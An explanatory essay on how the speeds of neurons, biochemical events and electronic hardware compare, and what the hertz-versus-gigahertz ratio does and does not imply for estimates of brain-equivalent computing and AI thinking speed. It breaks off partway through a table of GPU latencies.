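# Chemical and electronic computing speeds, and what they imply for estimates of artificial intelligence

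## The comparison between hertz and gigahertz

The human brain and the digital computer both process information using electrical signals and enormous numbers of small parts. The brain's basic part is the neuron, a nerve cell that gathers signals from other cells and, when enough arrive together, sends out a spike. The spike is an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that travels down a thin fibre, the axon, to a junction with the next cell, the synapse. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which carries the signal across and starts a new electrical change in the next cell. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), an essay by the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo, puts the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

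The basic part of a computer is the transistor, a tiny switch that a voltage opens or closes. Most chips run their transistors in step with a timing signal, and the clock rate is how many times a second that signal ticks. One tick a second is one hertz (Hz), and a billion ticks a second is one gigahertz (GHz).

People have compared the speeds of the two kinds of part since the 1940s, often in order to say something about artificial intelligence. In its simplest form the comparison is a single division. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and an ordinary processor ticks about 2 billion times a second:

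2,000,000,000 Hz ÷ 200 Hz = 10,000,000

So the electronic part is ten million times faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used these two figures in *Superintelligence* (2014), and they are still the usual ones.

People draw three different conclusions from the factor of ten million. The first is about how much computing power equals a brain, usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, meaning additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). The second is about how fast a faithful computer model of a brain would run compared with the living original. The third is about how quickly an artificial mind, which may not copy a brain at all, would finish a piece of work that takes a person an hour.

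These claims are easy to confuse because they all sound like "computers are faster". Creative Computing's *Primer on Artificial Intelligence* (1977), a popular text, goes straight from nerve pulses of a thousandth of a second to a brain that can process only 50 billion bits in a conscious lifetime. That doesn't follow, because a single nerve fibre pulsing a thousand times a second would produce 50 billion pulses in about nineteen months.

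### Latency, throughput and serial depth

A bakery illustrates how clock rate differs from latency, throughput, parallelism and serial depth. A loaf must be mixed, left to rise, shaped and baked, in that order. If this takes four hours, then four hours is the latency, the time from the start of a job to its result. The bakery may still make 500 loaves a day, which is its throughput, because it works on many loaves at once, which is parallelism. The serial depth is the number of stages that must follow one another, in this case four. Ten more bakers and ten more ovens would raise the throughput, but a customer would wait just as long for a single loaf because each stage depends on the one before it. The closest equivalent to a clock rate is the speed of a baker's hands, which doesn't determine either throughput or latency on its own.

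John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), written while he was designing one of the first electronic computers, describes a tradeoff between time and equipment in multiplication. To multiply two numbers of 27 binary digits, a machine must pair every digit of one with every digit of the other, which takes 729 steps, and collecting the results brings the total to 1,000 or 1,500. A machine can take these steps one at a time, or it can form all 27 partial products at once and add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which needs only five rounds of addition. Von Neumann wrote that such shortcuts reduce the time only by the factor by which they increase the number of parts.

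He chose to do one thing at a time because his parts were fast. At a microsecond a step, a multiplication that needs 1,500 steps takes only 1.5 milliseconds. With parts as slow as a synapse, which he put at about a millisecond, the same multiplication would take 1.5 seconds. A brain that has to act within a second therefore can't work one step at a time.

### Why the ratio settles none of the three conclusions

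How much computing power equals a brain depends on throughput, meaning how many parts there are and how much each one does. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals a second, and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second (he also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴). The firing rate is one of the four factors, and a computer's clock rate is not among them. Open Philanthropy's later *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* takes the same approach, treating the number of spikes that cross synapses each second and the FLOPs that each one is worth as separate questions.

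Luo's essay mixes the two kinds of number. He also reaches ten million, but by dividing a personal computer's 10 billion additions a second by the fastest neurons' rate of about 1,000 spikes a second. This compares the output of a whole machine with that of one cell. He writes that the brain can perform "at most about a thousand basic operations per second", but that limit applies to a single neuron. If each of the brain's 100 billion neurons fired just once a second, the brain would produce ten times as many spikes as his computer performs additions. Luo knows this and spends most of the essay on parallelism, but he gives the ratio first.

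The hertz comparison misleads about simulation for a different reason, which is that one processor core has to model many neurons. Suppose a 2 GHz core models 100 billion neurons and can update one neuron per clock tick, which is a very generous assumption. One pass over the whole brain then takes 50 seconds. Simulations advance in time steps that often represent 0.1 or 1 millisecond of biological time. With 1-millisecond steps, 50 seconds of computing produces a thousandth of a second of brain activity, so the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the biological time it covers, is 50,000. The core is ten million times faster than a neuron, but the simulation runs 50,000 times slower than the brain because one core is modelling all 100 billion cells. With enough cores, the speed-up (the inverse of the real-time factor) might pass 1. But the cores would have to pass spikes to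 one another at every step, and neither hertz figure includes the latency of those messages.

Comparing thinking speeds also requires knowing the serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a decision takes a brain 100 dependent steps at 200 steps a second, or half a second. At 2 billion ticks a second, a program that needed only 100 ticks for the same decision would finish in 50 billionths of a second, ten million times faster than the brain. If the program needed a billion dependent ticks, it would also take half a second. A better way to measure an actual system's thinking speed is to time it on actual work. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) does this for language, comparing people with language models (the programs behind chatbots) by the power each needs and the rate at which each turns input into output.

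Fast parts still matter. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. When a task has many steps that must be done in order, adding workers cannot make up for slow ones. I think this is the sound part of the argument from hertz, though it gives no estimate of how much speed helps.

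### From vacuum tubes to *Superintelligence*

The earliest versions of the comparison had much smaller ratios and generally more careful conclusions. In the 1945 report, the ratio is little more than an aside. Von Neumann planned to use vacuum tubes, which did the transistor's job in early machines, and noted that they reacted in a microsecond and synapses in a millisecond, a factor of a thousand.

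Turing (1950) also gave a factor of a thousand, without saying where he got it. His paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, and he was asking what it would take to build a machine that could play. He thought that the hard part was the programming and that more speed was probably unnecessary. The parts of existing machines that corresponded to nerve cells were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which gave a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed "arising in many ways". So Turing treated the gap as an allowance that an inefficient program could use up. He did not infer that the machine would think a thousand times faster than a person, and if the program used up the whole margin, the machine would think no faster than a person.

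Von Neumann returned to the subject in a 1948 lecture in Pasadena, which shows the difficulty of choosing a figure for the neuron's speed. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he said that a nerve cell responds in perhaps 1/2,000 of a second but needs at least 1/200 of a second to recover before it can respond again. He used the recovery time for his comparison. Against a tube that acts a million times a second, that makes a ratio of 5,000, which he cut to 2,000 because tubes in computers hardly ever run without pause. He also compared size and energy use. The tube was about a billion times bigger than the neuron and used about a billion times the energy, so despite its greater speed, it was worse by a factor of around a million relative to its size and power.

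The 200 Hz rate is based on recovery time, which limits how often one neuron can fire and is not quite the same as the time a step takes. Recovery time is the right figure for a machine that must reuse the same few parts. But in a chain of different neurons that each fire once, no cell has to recover before the signal can move on. The shorter response time is then the relevant figure, and the ratio falls from 5,000 to 500.

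Von Neumann's fullest treatment is *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), which grew out of Yale's invitation to give the Silliman Lectures in 1956; his wife Klara describes the invitation in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. By then transistors had arrived, and the machine's speed advantage had grown to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10⁵. The brain's advantage in size and in energy was a factor of between 10⁸ and 10⁹. Dividing one by the other, von Neumann concluded that the brain can perform about 10⁴ times as many actions in a given time as artificial equipment of the same size or power. He therefore expected large natural systems to be highly parallel and large artificial ones to be more serial. But he warned that a single figure of merit is not completely valid, because some operations need the results of others and cannot run in parallel with them, so many slow parts and a few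 fast ones are not freely interchangeable.

| Year | Source | Electronic part | Nerve cell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | von Neumann, EDVAC report | 1 microsecond | about 1 millisecond at the synapse | 1,000 |
| 1948 | von Neumann, Pasadena lecture | 1 million actions a second | 1/200 second to recover | 5,000, cut to 2,000 |
| 1950 | Turing | no figure | no figure | about 1,000 |
| 1958 | *The Computer and the Brain* | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ second | about 0.015 second to recover | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
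| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | about 2 GHz | about 200 Hz at peak | 10⁷ |
| 2018 | Nautilus (Luo) | 10 billion additions a second | about 1,000 spikes a second | 10⁷ |

Bostrom gives neurons the same speed that von Neumann did in 1948, 200 hertz. The electronic component he uses for comparison is 2,000 times faster than von Neumann's, so the ratio of electronic to neural speed rises from 5,000 to ten million.

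AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage from *Superintelligence*. The passage claims less than its reputation suggests. Bostrom infers that the brain has to rely on massive parallelism and cannot quickly do anything that needs a long sequence of operations. Anything it does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred sequential steps, perhaps only a few dozen. Many useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel, so a mind that combined fast serial processing with the brain's kind of pattern-matching could do many tasks far more efficiently. He does not say there that such a mind would think ten million times faster. He also says that the brain still compared favourably with digital computers in total computing power, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's processing power.

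Bostrom also compares signal speeds. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, while processor cores can communicate with light, at 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times faster. If a signal must be able to travel between any two points of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain can occupy at most about 0.11 cubic metres, and an electronic system about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. The figure for the brain is correct, because a signal moving at 120 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, and a sphere 60 centimetres across has that volume. The electronic figure is about a third of what the full speed of light would give. It fits a signal at about 70 per cent of that speed, roughly what optical fibre allows, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

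Both of Bostrom's figures for the brain are top speeds. In an essay from the vacuum-tube era, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch also gave 200 firings a second as the maximum for nerve cells, but put their usual average nearer 20. Using that average instead of the peak raises Bostrom's ratio between computer and brain speeds from ten million to a hundred million. McCulloch also wrote that the fastest nerve fibres carry a pulse 150 yards in a second, and the slowest carry it one foot.

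## Measured speeds of chemical reactions, neurons and chemical computers

A firing rate describes only one kind of event in a nerve cell, and other events are much faster or slower. Glutamate, the neurotransmitter at most of the brain's excitatory synapses, crosses from one cell to the next in under a microsecond. A cell takes about 24 seconds to build one protein, more than 50 million times as long. Any single figure for the speed of brain chemistry therefore depends on which event is measured.

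### Enzymes

Most chemical reactions in a cell depend on enzymes, proteins that each speed up a particular reaction. To measure an enzyme's speed, biochemists give it more raw material than it can handle and work out how many molecules each enzyme molecule converts per second. They call this the turnover number.

The best-known enzymes are fast. *Maximum turnover numbers of some enzymes*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, lists figures from a standard biochemistry textbook. It gives 600,000 reactions a second for carbonic anhydrase, which combines carbon dioxide with water. The slowest enzyme listed, lysozyme, catalyzes one reaction every two seconds.

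Carbonic anhydrase is unusually fast, though. In *The moderately efficient enzyme* (2011), Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes. BioNumbers' *Median turnover number for the entire data set of enzymes* quotes their median of about 10 reactions a second, with about 60 per cent of the values between 1 and 100. The typical enzyme is therefore about 60,000 times slower than carbonic anhydrase, and at least 100,000 times slower than the theoretical limit, which the same entry puts at one to ten million reactions a second.

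Nearly all of these measurements come from test tubes, and an enzyme may behave differently in a living cell. *Global characterization of in vivo enzyme catalytic rates* (2016) compared test-tube values with the highest rates that enzymes reached inside the bacterium *E. coli*. On a logarithmic scale, the test-tube values accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the rates inside the cell. Test-tube values are therefore good enough to place enzymes within a factor of ten or so, but they don't reliably predict the rate of any single enzyme.

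A turnover number is also the rate of a single enzyme molecule. If each copy of an enzyme catalyzes ten reactions a second, a cell with a thousand copies gets 10,000 reactions a second, but each reaction still takes a tenth of a second.

### Diffusion over short and long distances

The product of a reaction still has to reach the molecule it acts on. Over short distances it usually gets there by diffusion, the random jostling that spreads a drop of ink through still water. A molecule moving at random keeps doubling back on itself, so it makes slower and slower progress away from its starting point. The typical time *t* that it needs to cover a distance *x* is

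t ≈ x² / 2D

where D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how freely the molecule moves. Because the distance is squared, going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long.

The synaptic cleft, the gap between two cells at a synapse, is about 20 nanometres wide, and *Synaptic Efficacy as a Function of Ionotropic Receptor Distribution* uses this value in its simulations. For a long time nobody could measure the diffusion coefficient D directly in such a small space. Zheng, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale diffusion in the synaptic cleft and beyond*, measured it by filling the spaces in slices of brain tissue with a fluorescent dye and hitting the dye with very short pulses of polarised laser light. Each pulse excites only the dye molecules that are aligned with it. These molecules tumble out of alignment before they emit light a few nanoseconds later, so the emitted light has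 lost some of its polarisation. The faster the polarisation falls, the more freely the dye is moving.

At giant synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, the dye moved 54 per cent as freely as in open fluid. Applying that percentage to glutamate gives a D of about 0.46 square micrometres per millisecond. A micrometre is a thousand nanometres, so for the cleft:

t ≈ (0.02 µm)² ÷ (2 × 0.46 µm²/ms) ≈ 0.0004 ms, or 0.4 microseconds

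The result is very different for a protein crossing a whole cell. BioNumbers' *Rule of thumb for time it takes protein to diffuse* uses a D of 10 square micrometres per second and a width of 21 micrometres, the size of a HeLa cell (a type of human cell common in laboratories):

t ≈ (21 µm)² ÷ (2 × 10 µm²/s) ≈ 22 seconds

BioNumbers itself divides by 6D, as the three-dimensional version of the formula requires, and gets about 7 seconds, which it rounds up to 10. Either way, the protein takes tens of millions of times longer than the glutamate. Most of the difference comes from the distance, which is about a thousand times greater and multiplies the time by about a million. The rest comes from the protein's diffusion coefficient, which is about 46 times smaller.

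The longest human axons are about a metre long. Glutamate would take about 34 years to diffuse that far at the diffusion coefficient that Zheng and colleagues found for the synaptic cleft. A spike in a fast axon travels the same distance in about 10 milliseconds. So nervous systems use diffusion across gaps of about 20 nanometres and electrical signals for almost all longer distances.

### From one neuron to the next

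When a spike reaches the end of an axon, it opens channels that let calcium into the cell. The calcium causes small packets of neurotransmitter to empty into the synaptic cleft, the gap between the two cells. The neurotransmitter then opens channels that let an electric current into the receiving cell.

These steps are difficult to time because the ends of most axons in the mammalian brain are very small, as Sabatini and Regehr (1996) described in *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*. In *Timing constraints of action potential evoked Ca2+ current and transmitter release*, Chao and Yang (2019) avoided this problem by studying the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the part of the brainstem that locates sounds. It is large enough for one electrode on each side, so they could record the calcium current and the receiving cell's response simultaneously.

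In young mice at 35 °C, calcium began to enter 0.20 milliseconds before the end of the spike, and the receiving cell responded 0.16 milliseconds after the end of the spike, for a total delay of 0.36 milliseconds. At 22 °C the delay was 0.52 milliseconds. The calcium channels were even more sensitive to temperature. At one test voltage, they took 1.85 milliseconds to activate at 22 °C and 0.66 milliseconds at 35 °C. Many laboratories record at room temperature because the tissue is easier to handle, which makes the brain look slower than it is.

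*Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* puts the delay at mammalian synapses at 150 to 500 microseconds at body temperature. Glutamate takes 0.4 microseconds to cross the cleft, at most about 0.3 per cent of that. Nearly all the delay at a chemical synapse comes from proteins changing shape as calcium channels open, packets of neurotransmitter fuse with the cell's surface and receptors respond.

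Pierce and Niu (2019), in *Stargazin and γ4 slow the channel opening and closing rates*, measured the last of these steps. They studied a form of the AMPA receptor, the channel behind most of the brain's fast signalling, in human kidney cells engineered to produce it. Washing glutamate over a cell is too slow, so they added it in an inactive, chemically "caged" form. A laser pulse then freed the glutamate within about 30 microseconds, and they recorded how quickly the current rose.

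With plenty of glutamate, the AMPA receptor alone opened in about 16 microseconds. When Pierce and Niu added either of two helper proteins, opening took 59 to 76 microseconds. These slower figures are probably closer to what happens in a living brain, where AMPA receptors usually work alongside such proteins. All these times are extrapolations, because Pierce and Niu measured the current at several glutamate concentrations and fitted a curve to find the rate at saturation. In one recording from the receptor alone, the measured current rose with a time constant of 240 microseconds.

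A channel that opens in 76 microseconds can't open 13,000 times a second, so converting that latency into a rate exaggerates how much work the channel can do. With its helper proteins, the same channel takes almost a millisecond to close, and it stops responding within about 7 to 11 milliseconds if glutamate remains present.

Other receptors are slower. *A comparative study of NETO1 and NETO2 on channel-opening kinetics* used the same laser method on the kainate receptor, another channel that glutamate opens. The opening time was about 0.17 milliseconds for the receptor alone and 1.1 milliseconds with one of its helper proteins.

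For questions about serial depth, the most useful figure is the time from a spike in one neuron to a spike in the next. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* reports an average of 1.41 milliseconds at 36 °C and 1.76 at 30 °C. This includes the spike's travel, the synaptic delay and the time the receiving cell takes to add up its inputs. At 1.41 milliseconds per step, a chain of neurons would complete about 700 dependent steps a second, 3.5 times as many as at Bostrom's figure of 200 hertz. But the measurements come from pairs in which one cell reliably sets off the other. A neuron that has to wait for signals from many cells will usually take longer, so 700 is better read as an upper limit than as a typical value.

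Spikes also take time to travel along axons. The fastest axons have a fatty insulating layer, myelin, and conduct spikes at about 100 metres a second, according to lecture slides from UC Berkeley's *MCB137L/237L* (2025). *Genesis of interictal spikes in the CA1*, a computer model of part of the hippocampus, assumes 0.1 metres a second for the axons of some inhibitory neurons. Over 10 centimetres, roughly the distance between distant parts of the brain, a spike would take a millisecond at the faster speed and a second at the slower one. In practice, slow axons tend to be short. Those in the model cause delays of 5 to 10 milliseconds, which implies a length of only 0.5 to 1 millimetre. Even these delays are at least ten times as long as the time a spike needs to cross a synapse.

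### Peak firing, average firing and timing

People often use "the speed of a neuron" to mean any of three things: its maximum firing rate, its usual firing rate, or how precisely it can time a single spike. The first two differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured peak firing rates in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They found 92 fast-spiking neurons, inhibitory cells whose spikes last only about 0.27 milliseconds, and injected more and more current into them until the spikes became too small to count. The cells' highest rates over half a second averaged 338 spikes a second, and the shortest gaps between two spikes corresponded to an average of 453 a second.

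A neuron's refractory period, the time after a spike during which it cannot fire again, can't be longer than the shortest gap between its spikes. A rate of 453 spikes a second means a gap of 2.2 milliseconds. The fastest cell reached 856 a second, so its refractory period was at most 1.2 milliseconds. Von Neumann's recovery time of 1/200 of a second, or 5 milliseconds, was several times too long for cells of this kind.

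The patients' illness could have distorted these results, because repeated seizures change how easily neurons fire. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between epileptic and non-epileptic tissue, but they had only 13 cells from patients without epilepsy. The monkey neurons they measured were faster than the human ones, averaging 450 spikes a second. Mouse neurons averaged 215 in the entorhinal cortex and 415 in the primary visual cortex.

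Fast-spiking cells make up only about a third to 40 per cent of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, and most cortical neurons are pyramidal cells, which are excitatory. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* compared the two types in slices from patients aged 1 to 21. Pyramidal cells kept up with 20 electrical pulses a second but not with 50 or 100, while fast-spiking cells fired throughout at 100. Inhibition from neighbouring cells explained only part of the difference, because when a drug blocked that inhibition, the pyramidal cells fired faster but still fell behind. So 200 hertz, the maximum that von Neumann, McCulloch and Bostrom all used, is too low for fast-spiking cells and probably higher than most pyramidal cells can sustain.

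Average firing rates are much lower. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report, uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second for the brain as a whole. Recordings from living brains range from 0.01 to 10, and the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He chose a lower range mainly because each spike uses energy, so the brain's known energy supply limits how many spikes there can be. On this basis, Lennie (2003) estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex. Lennie also calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

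The recorded rates are also likely to be too high, because an electrode finds a neuron by its spikes and can miss one that rarely fires. Carlsmith cites one estimate that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He doesn't rule out an average of 10, but it would mean Lennie was wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

By these figures, McCulloch's average of 20 looks far too high. The average of 100 in Bostrom's 1998 calculation looks even less accurate, at 100 to 1,000 times the values in Carlsmith's range. The peak that Wang and colleagues measured is about 2,000 times Lennie's estimate for the cortex.

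A neuron that rarely fires can still time its spikes precisely. Hearing is the clearest example. A person's ears are about 20 centimetres apart, so a sound from directly to one side reaches the far ear a little over half a millisecond late. If the source is only 5 degrees off centre, the difference is about 50 microseconds, less than a fifth of the duration of a fast-spiking neuron's spike. Neuroscientists think that the circuit containing the calyx of Held compares the arrival times of spikes on a scale of microseconds to work out where a sound is coming from. This precision in timing doesn't mean that any neuron in the circuit performs a million operations a second.

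### Cascades, new proteins and lasting change

Many of the brain's chemical signals last longer than a spike. Cells often switch a protein on or off by attaching a phosphate group to it (phosphorylation) or removing one. *Enzymes and their turnover numbers* gives the timescale for this as milliseconds. One of its examples, the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, can process 971 molecules a second, or about one per millisecond. Without an enzyme, half of the phosphate bonds in a sample would still be intact after a million years.

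Phosphorylation is often one step in a cascade. When a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor that has no channel of its own, the receptor activates a protein inside the cell, which activates an enzyme, whose products activate further enzymes. Five steps would take half a second at the median enzyme's pace of a tenth of a second per step, or 5 milliseconds at the pace of alkaline phosphatase. In real cascades, molecules also take time to diffuse and build up, and the effects generally appear over tens of milliseconds to many seconds.

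Making a new protein takes longer still. A ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins one unit at a time, takes 24 seconds to make a typical one, according to Codon, a biology newsletter. Cells also copy DNA one unit at a time. *Enzymes and their turnover numbers* gives rates of about 50 units a second in cells like ours and nearly 1,000 in some bacteria.

Long-lasting changes in the strength of synapses, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of long-term memory, generally require new proteins. Researchers usually study these changes by stimulating a group of synapses and testing their strength over the following hours. The time needed to make proteins and for them to diffuse explains some of the delay. After 24 seconds of assembly, a protein with a diffusion coefficient of 10 square micrometres per second would take about 8 minutes to diffuse 100 micrometres along a dendrite (one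 of the branches on which a neuron receives signals), and about 14 hours to diffuse a millimetre. Diffusion may be even slower than this, since Zheng and colleagues found that their dye moved only 30 per cent as freely in dendrites as in open fluid, compared with 54 per cent in the main body of the cell. Neurons shorten the delay by carrying some proteins on molecular motors and making others close to the synapse.

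### Computers made from chemical reactions

Engineers have also built computers out of chemical reactions alone. The University of Minnesota's *Chemistry for computing* describes one that uses acids and bases, which Marc Riedel, an engineer there, developed with scientists at Brown University. Each binary digit is a pair of liquids, with acid first for one value and base first for the other, so swapping them turns a 1 into a 0.

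Mixing three equal volumes of liquid, each either a strong acid or an equally strong base, finds the majority. The mixture is acidic if at least two of the volumes are acid, and basic if at least two are base. If the third input is always base, the mixture is acidic only when both other inputs are acid, which is the logical operation AND. Majority and inversion together can produce any logic circuit. The team used the method to run, but not to train, a neural network that sorts inputs into categories with about 99 per cent accuracy.

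A strong acid and a strong base react very quickly, and the University of Minnesota lists speed among the method's advantages. But a robot had to measure and mix the liquids at every step. That surely takes far longer than the reaction, so the reaction's speed is a poor guide to the computer's speed.

The other limit is serial depth. In the example above, one part of base cancels one part of acid, and the remaining part of acid is spread over three volumes, so the mixture is a third as strong as the original acid. If this happens at every layer, the signal has 1/243 of its original strength after five layers and less than 1/59,000 after ten. Eventually the liquid is too close to neutral to read. Riedel's team has suggested using valves to restore the acidity between layers, or redesigning circuits to use fewer layers. An electronic logic gate doesn't have this problem because it draws on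 a power supply to restore its output to full strength.

DNA is the most widely studied material for chemical computing, but its slowness is a known drawback. In 2011, Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at the California Institute of Technology built a circuit from 130 DNA strands that found the square root of a four-bit number, rounded down to a whole number. The circuit worked by strand displacement, in which a free strand attaches to the exposed end of a double strand and replaces one of its two strands. The released strand can then do the same elsewhere. The calculation took hours because the strands had to meet by chance in a dilute solution and each stage of the circuit depended on strands from the one before. An ordinary processor can find a square root in about ten nanoseconds, hundreds of billions of times faster.

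A brain is also a chemical computer, and it recognises a face in well under a second. Not all of its reactions are faster than those in a test tube of DNA, but a neurotransmitter has only about 20 nanometres to cross, and electrical signals cover the longer distances.

### Biochemistry and the hertz

People comparing biochemistry with computers sometimes say that biochemistry runs at hertz rates, or about one event a second. The table converts the measured times into rates and compares each with 1 hertz in powers of ten, so 3 means a thousand times faster and −1 means ten times slower.

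| Event | Time | Rate per second | Powers of ten from 1 Hz | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamate crosses the synaptic cleft | 0.4 microseconds | 2,300,000 | 6.4 | worked from Zheng and colleagues |
| Carbonic anhydrase, one reaction | 1.7 microseconds | 600,000 | 5.8 | BioNumbers |
| AMPA receptor opens, with helper protein | 59–76 microseconds | 13,000–17,000 | 4.1–4.2 | Pierce and Niu |
| Synaptic delay | 0.15–0.5 milliseconds | 2,000–6,700 | 3.3–3.8 | *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* |
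| Human fast-spiking neuron, peak firing | 2.2–3 milliseconds | 338–453 | 2.5–2.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| Median enzyme, one reaction | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 1 | BioNumbers |
| Average neuron, between spikes | 1–10 seconds | 0.1–1 | −1 to 0 | Open Philanthropy |
| Protein diffuses across a HeLa cell | 22 seconds | 0.05 | −1.3 | worked from BioNumbers |
| Ribosome makes a protein | 24 seconds | 0.04 | −1.4 | Codon |
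| Protein diffuses 1 millimetre | 14 hours | 0.00002 | −4.7 | worked from BioNumbers |

The claimed speed holds for the average neuron and is off by a factor of ten for the median enzyme. It is too low by a factor of a few hundred for peak firing, several thousand for the synapse, and about a million for the fastest events. It is too high by a factor of 50,000 for long-distance diffusion.

Enzymes and firing neurons can repeat at the rates in the table, but a receptor cannot, because it has to close before it can open again, so its rate is less meaningful. Among the events that do repeat, carbonic anhydrase's reaction is still nearly a million times faster than 1 hertz. In a chain of neurons, each has to wait for the one before, and the relevant rate is up to about 700 steps a second. Taking "hertz rates" literally as 1 hertz would therefore understate the brain's serial speed by a factor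 of up to about 700.

However, all of these events take much longer than a processor's clock cycle. A 2 GHz chip completes more than 3,000 cycles in the time carbonic anhydrase takes to catalyze one reaction, and nearly 900 in the time glutamate takes to cross the synaptic cleft.

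## Measured speeds of electronic hardware

A computer chip also does different things at very different speeds. A transistor switches in a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while a message to a chip in another machine takes around ten microseconds, over a million times as long. The length of a clock cycle falls between the two.

Most of the measurements below come from graphics processors (GPUs). These chips were first built to draw images, but they now do most AI computing because each contains thousands of arithmetic units that work at once.

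### From a transistor to a message between machines

The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022, ran at 1.83 GHz in one of these tests, so each clock cycle lasted 0.55 nanoseconds. A cycle is around a hundred times longer than a transistor's switching time because a signal has to pass through perhaps 20 logic gates in sequence between ticks. Each gate contains several transistors and has wires to charge, and designers make the cycle slightly longer than the slowest sequence needs.

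Even simple arithmetic takes more than one cycle. Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, timed a chain of operations that each needed the previous result, so the chip couldn't overlap them. A combined multiplication and addition took four cycles on both the H100 and the RTX 5080, a gaming GPU. At 1.83 GHz, four cycles take 2.2 nanoseconds.

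GPUs also have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured 128 cycles for a large block instruction on the H200, a close relative of the H100. The instruction performs 262,144 multiply-adds in 32 times the time of a single one. For the newer B200, they report about 11 cycles regardless of block size. This is unlikely to be the time to finish the work, because it would imply more than ten times the throughput they measured for the whole chip. It may be the time before the chip can accept another instruction.

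Most calculations also need data from memory. A GPU keeps recently used data in fast caches on the chip and the rest in separate memory chips beside it. Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026) timed single reads in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*. They filled memory with a chain of addresses, each giving the location of the next, so that no read could begin before the previous one finished. A read took about 17 nanoseconds from the small cache next to each core (L1), 145 from the large cache that all cores share (L2) and 353 from off-chip memory.

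The last two are 265 and 646 cycles. Jarmusch and colleagues measured 273 and 659. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, measured 265 and 656 on the H800, a version of the chip for the Chinese market. The results from the three separate groups agree to within a few per cent.

Distance also affects read times within a chip. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each with its own cache and off-chip memory. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a read took 552 cycles from the nearer memory and 920 from the farther one. A read from the farther cache took 725 cycles, longer than one from the nearer memory. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that crossing to the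 other half of the B300, a later chip with the same layout, added 193 nanoseconds to a memory read.

Converting cycles to nanoseconds is only approximate, because a chip's clock rate changes with its load and temperature. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) recorded a B200 running at 1,485 to 1,965 MHz, so the 552 cycles could take from 281 to 372 nanoseconds. In *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), one GPU went from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within a single session.

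A GPU also depends on the computer's main processor to launch programs on it. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) reports that launching an empty program on an H100 took 2.375 microseconds. Other hardware can be much slower. *Dalek* (2025) reports about 5 microseconds for the RTX 4090, another gaming GPU, and about 90 microseconds for Intel's Arc 770.

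Large AI models run on several chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results. *Every Microsecond Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) measured a one-way trip between two of NVIDIA's GB200 chips at 0.79 microseconds, by bouncing a value back and forth and subtracting the time spent on the caches at each end. The paper also timed a common operation in which every chip contributes some numbers and receives the total. The hardware needs at least 1.4 microseconds for this. Among four chips, an older method in NVIDIA's standard software took 11.0 microseconds, and the paper's improved version took 2.37. *NCCLbpf* (2026) reports about 32 microseconds for the same operation with small messages among eight B300 chips.

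Messages between machines go through network cards. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) reports round-trip times of 16.0 to 24.3 microseconds for a small message sent this way between two H100 GPUs.

The table converts all the times at the H100's 1.83 GHz, although some of the measurements come from other chips.

| Event | Cycles | Nanoseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor switches | about 0.01 | a few thousandths | typical figure |
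| One clock cycle | 1 | 0.55 | Manjunath and Ramachandra M |
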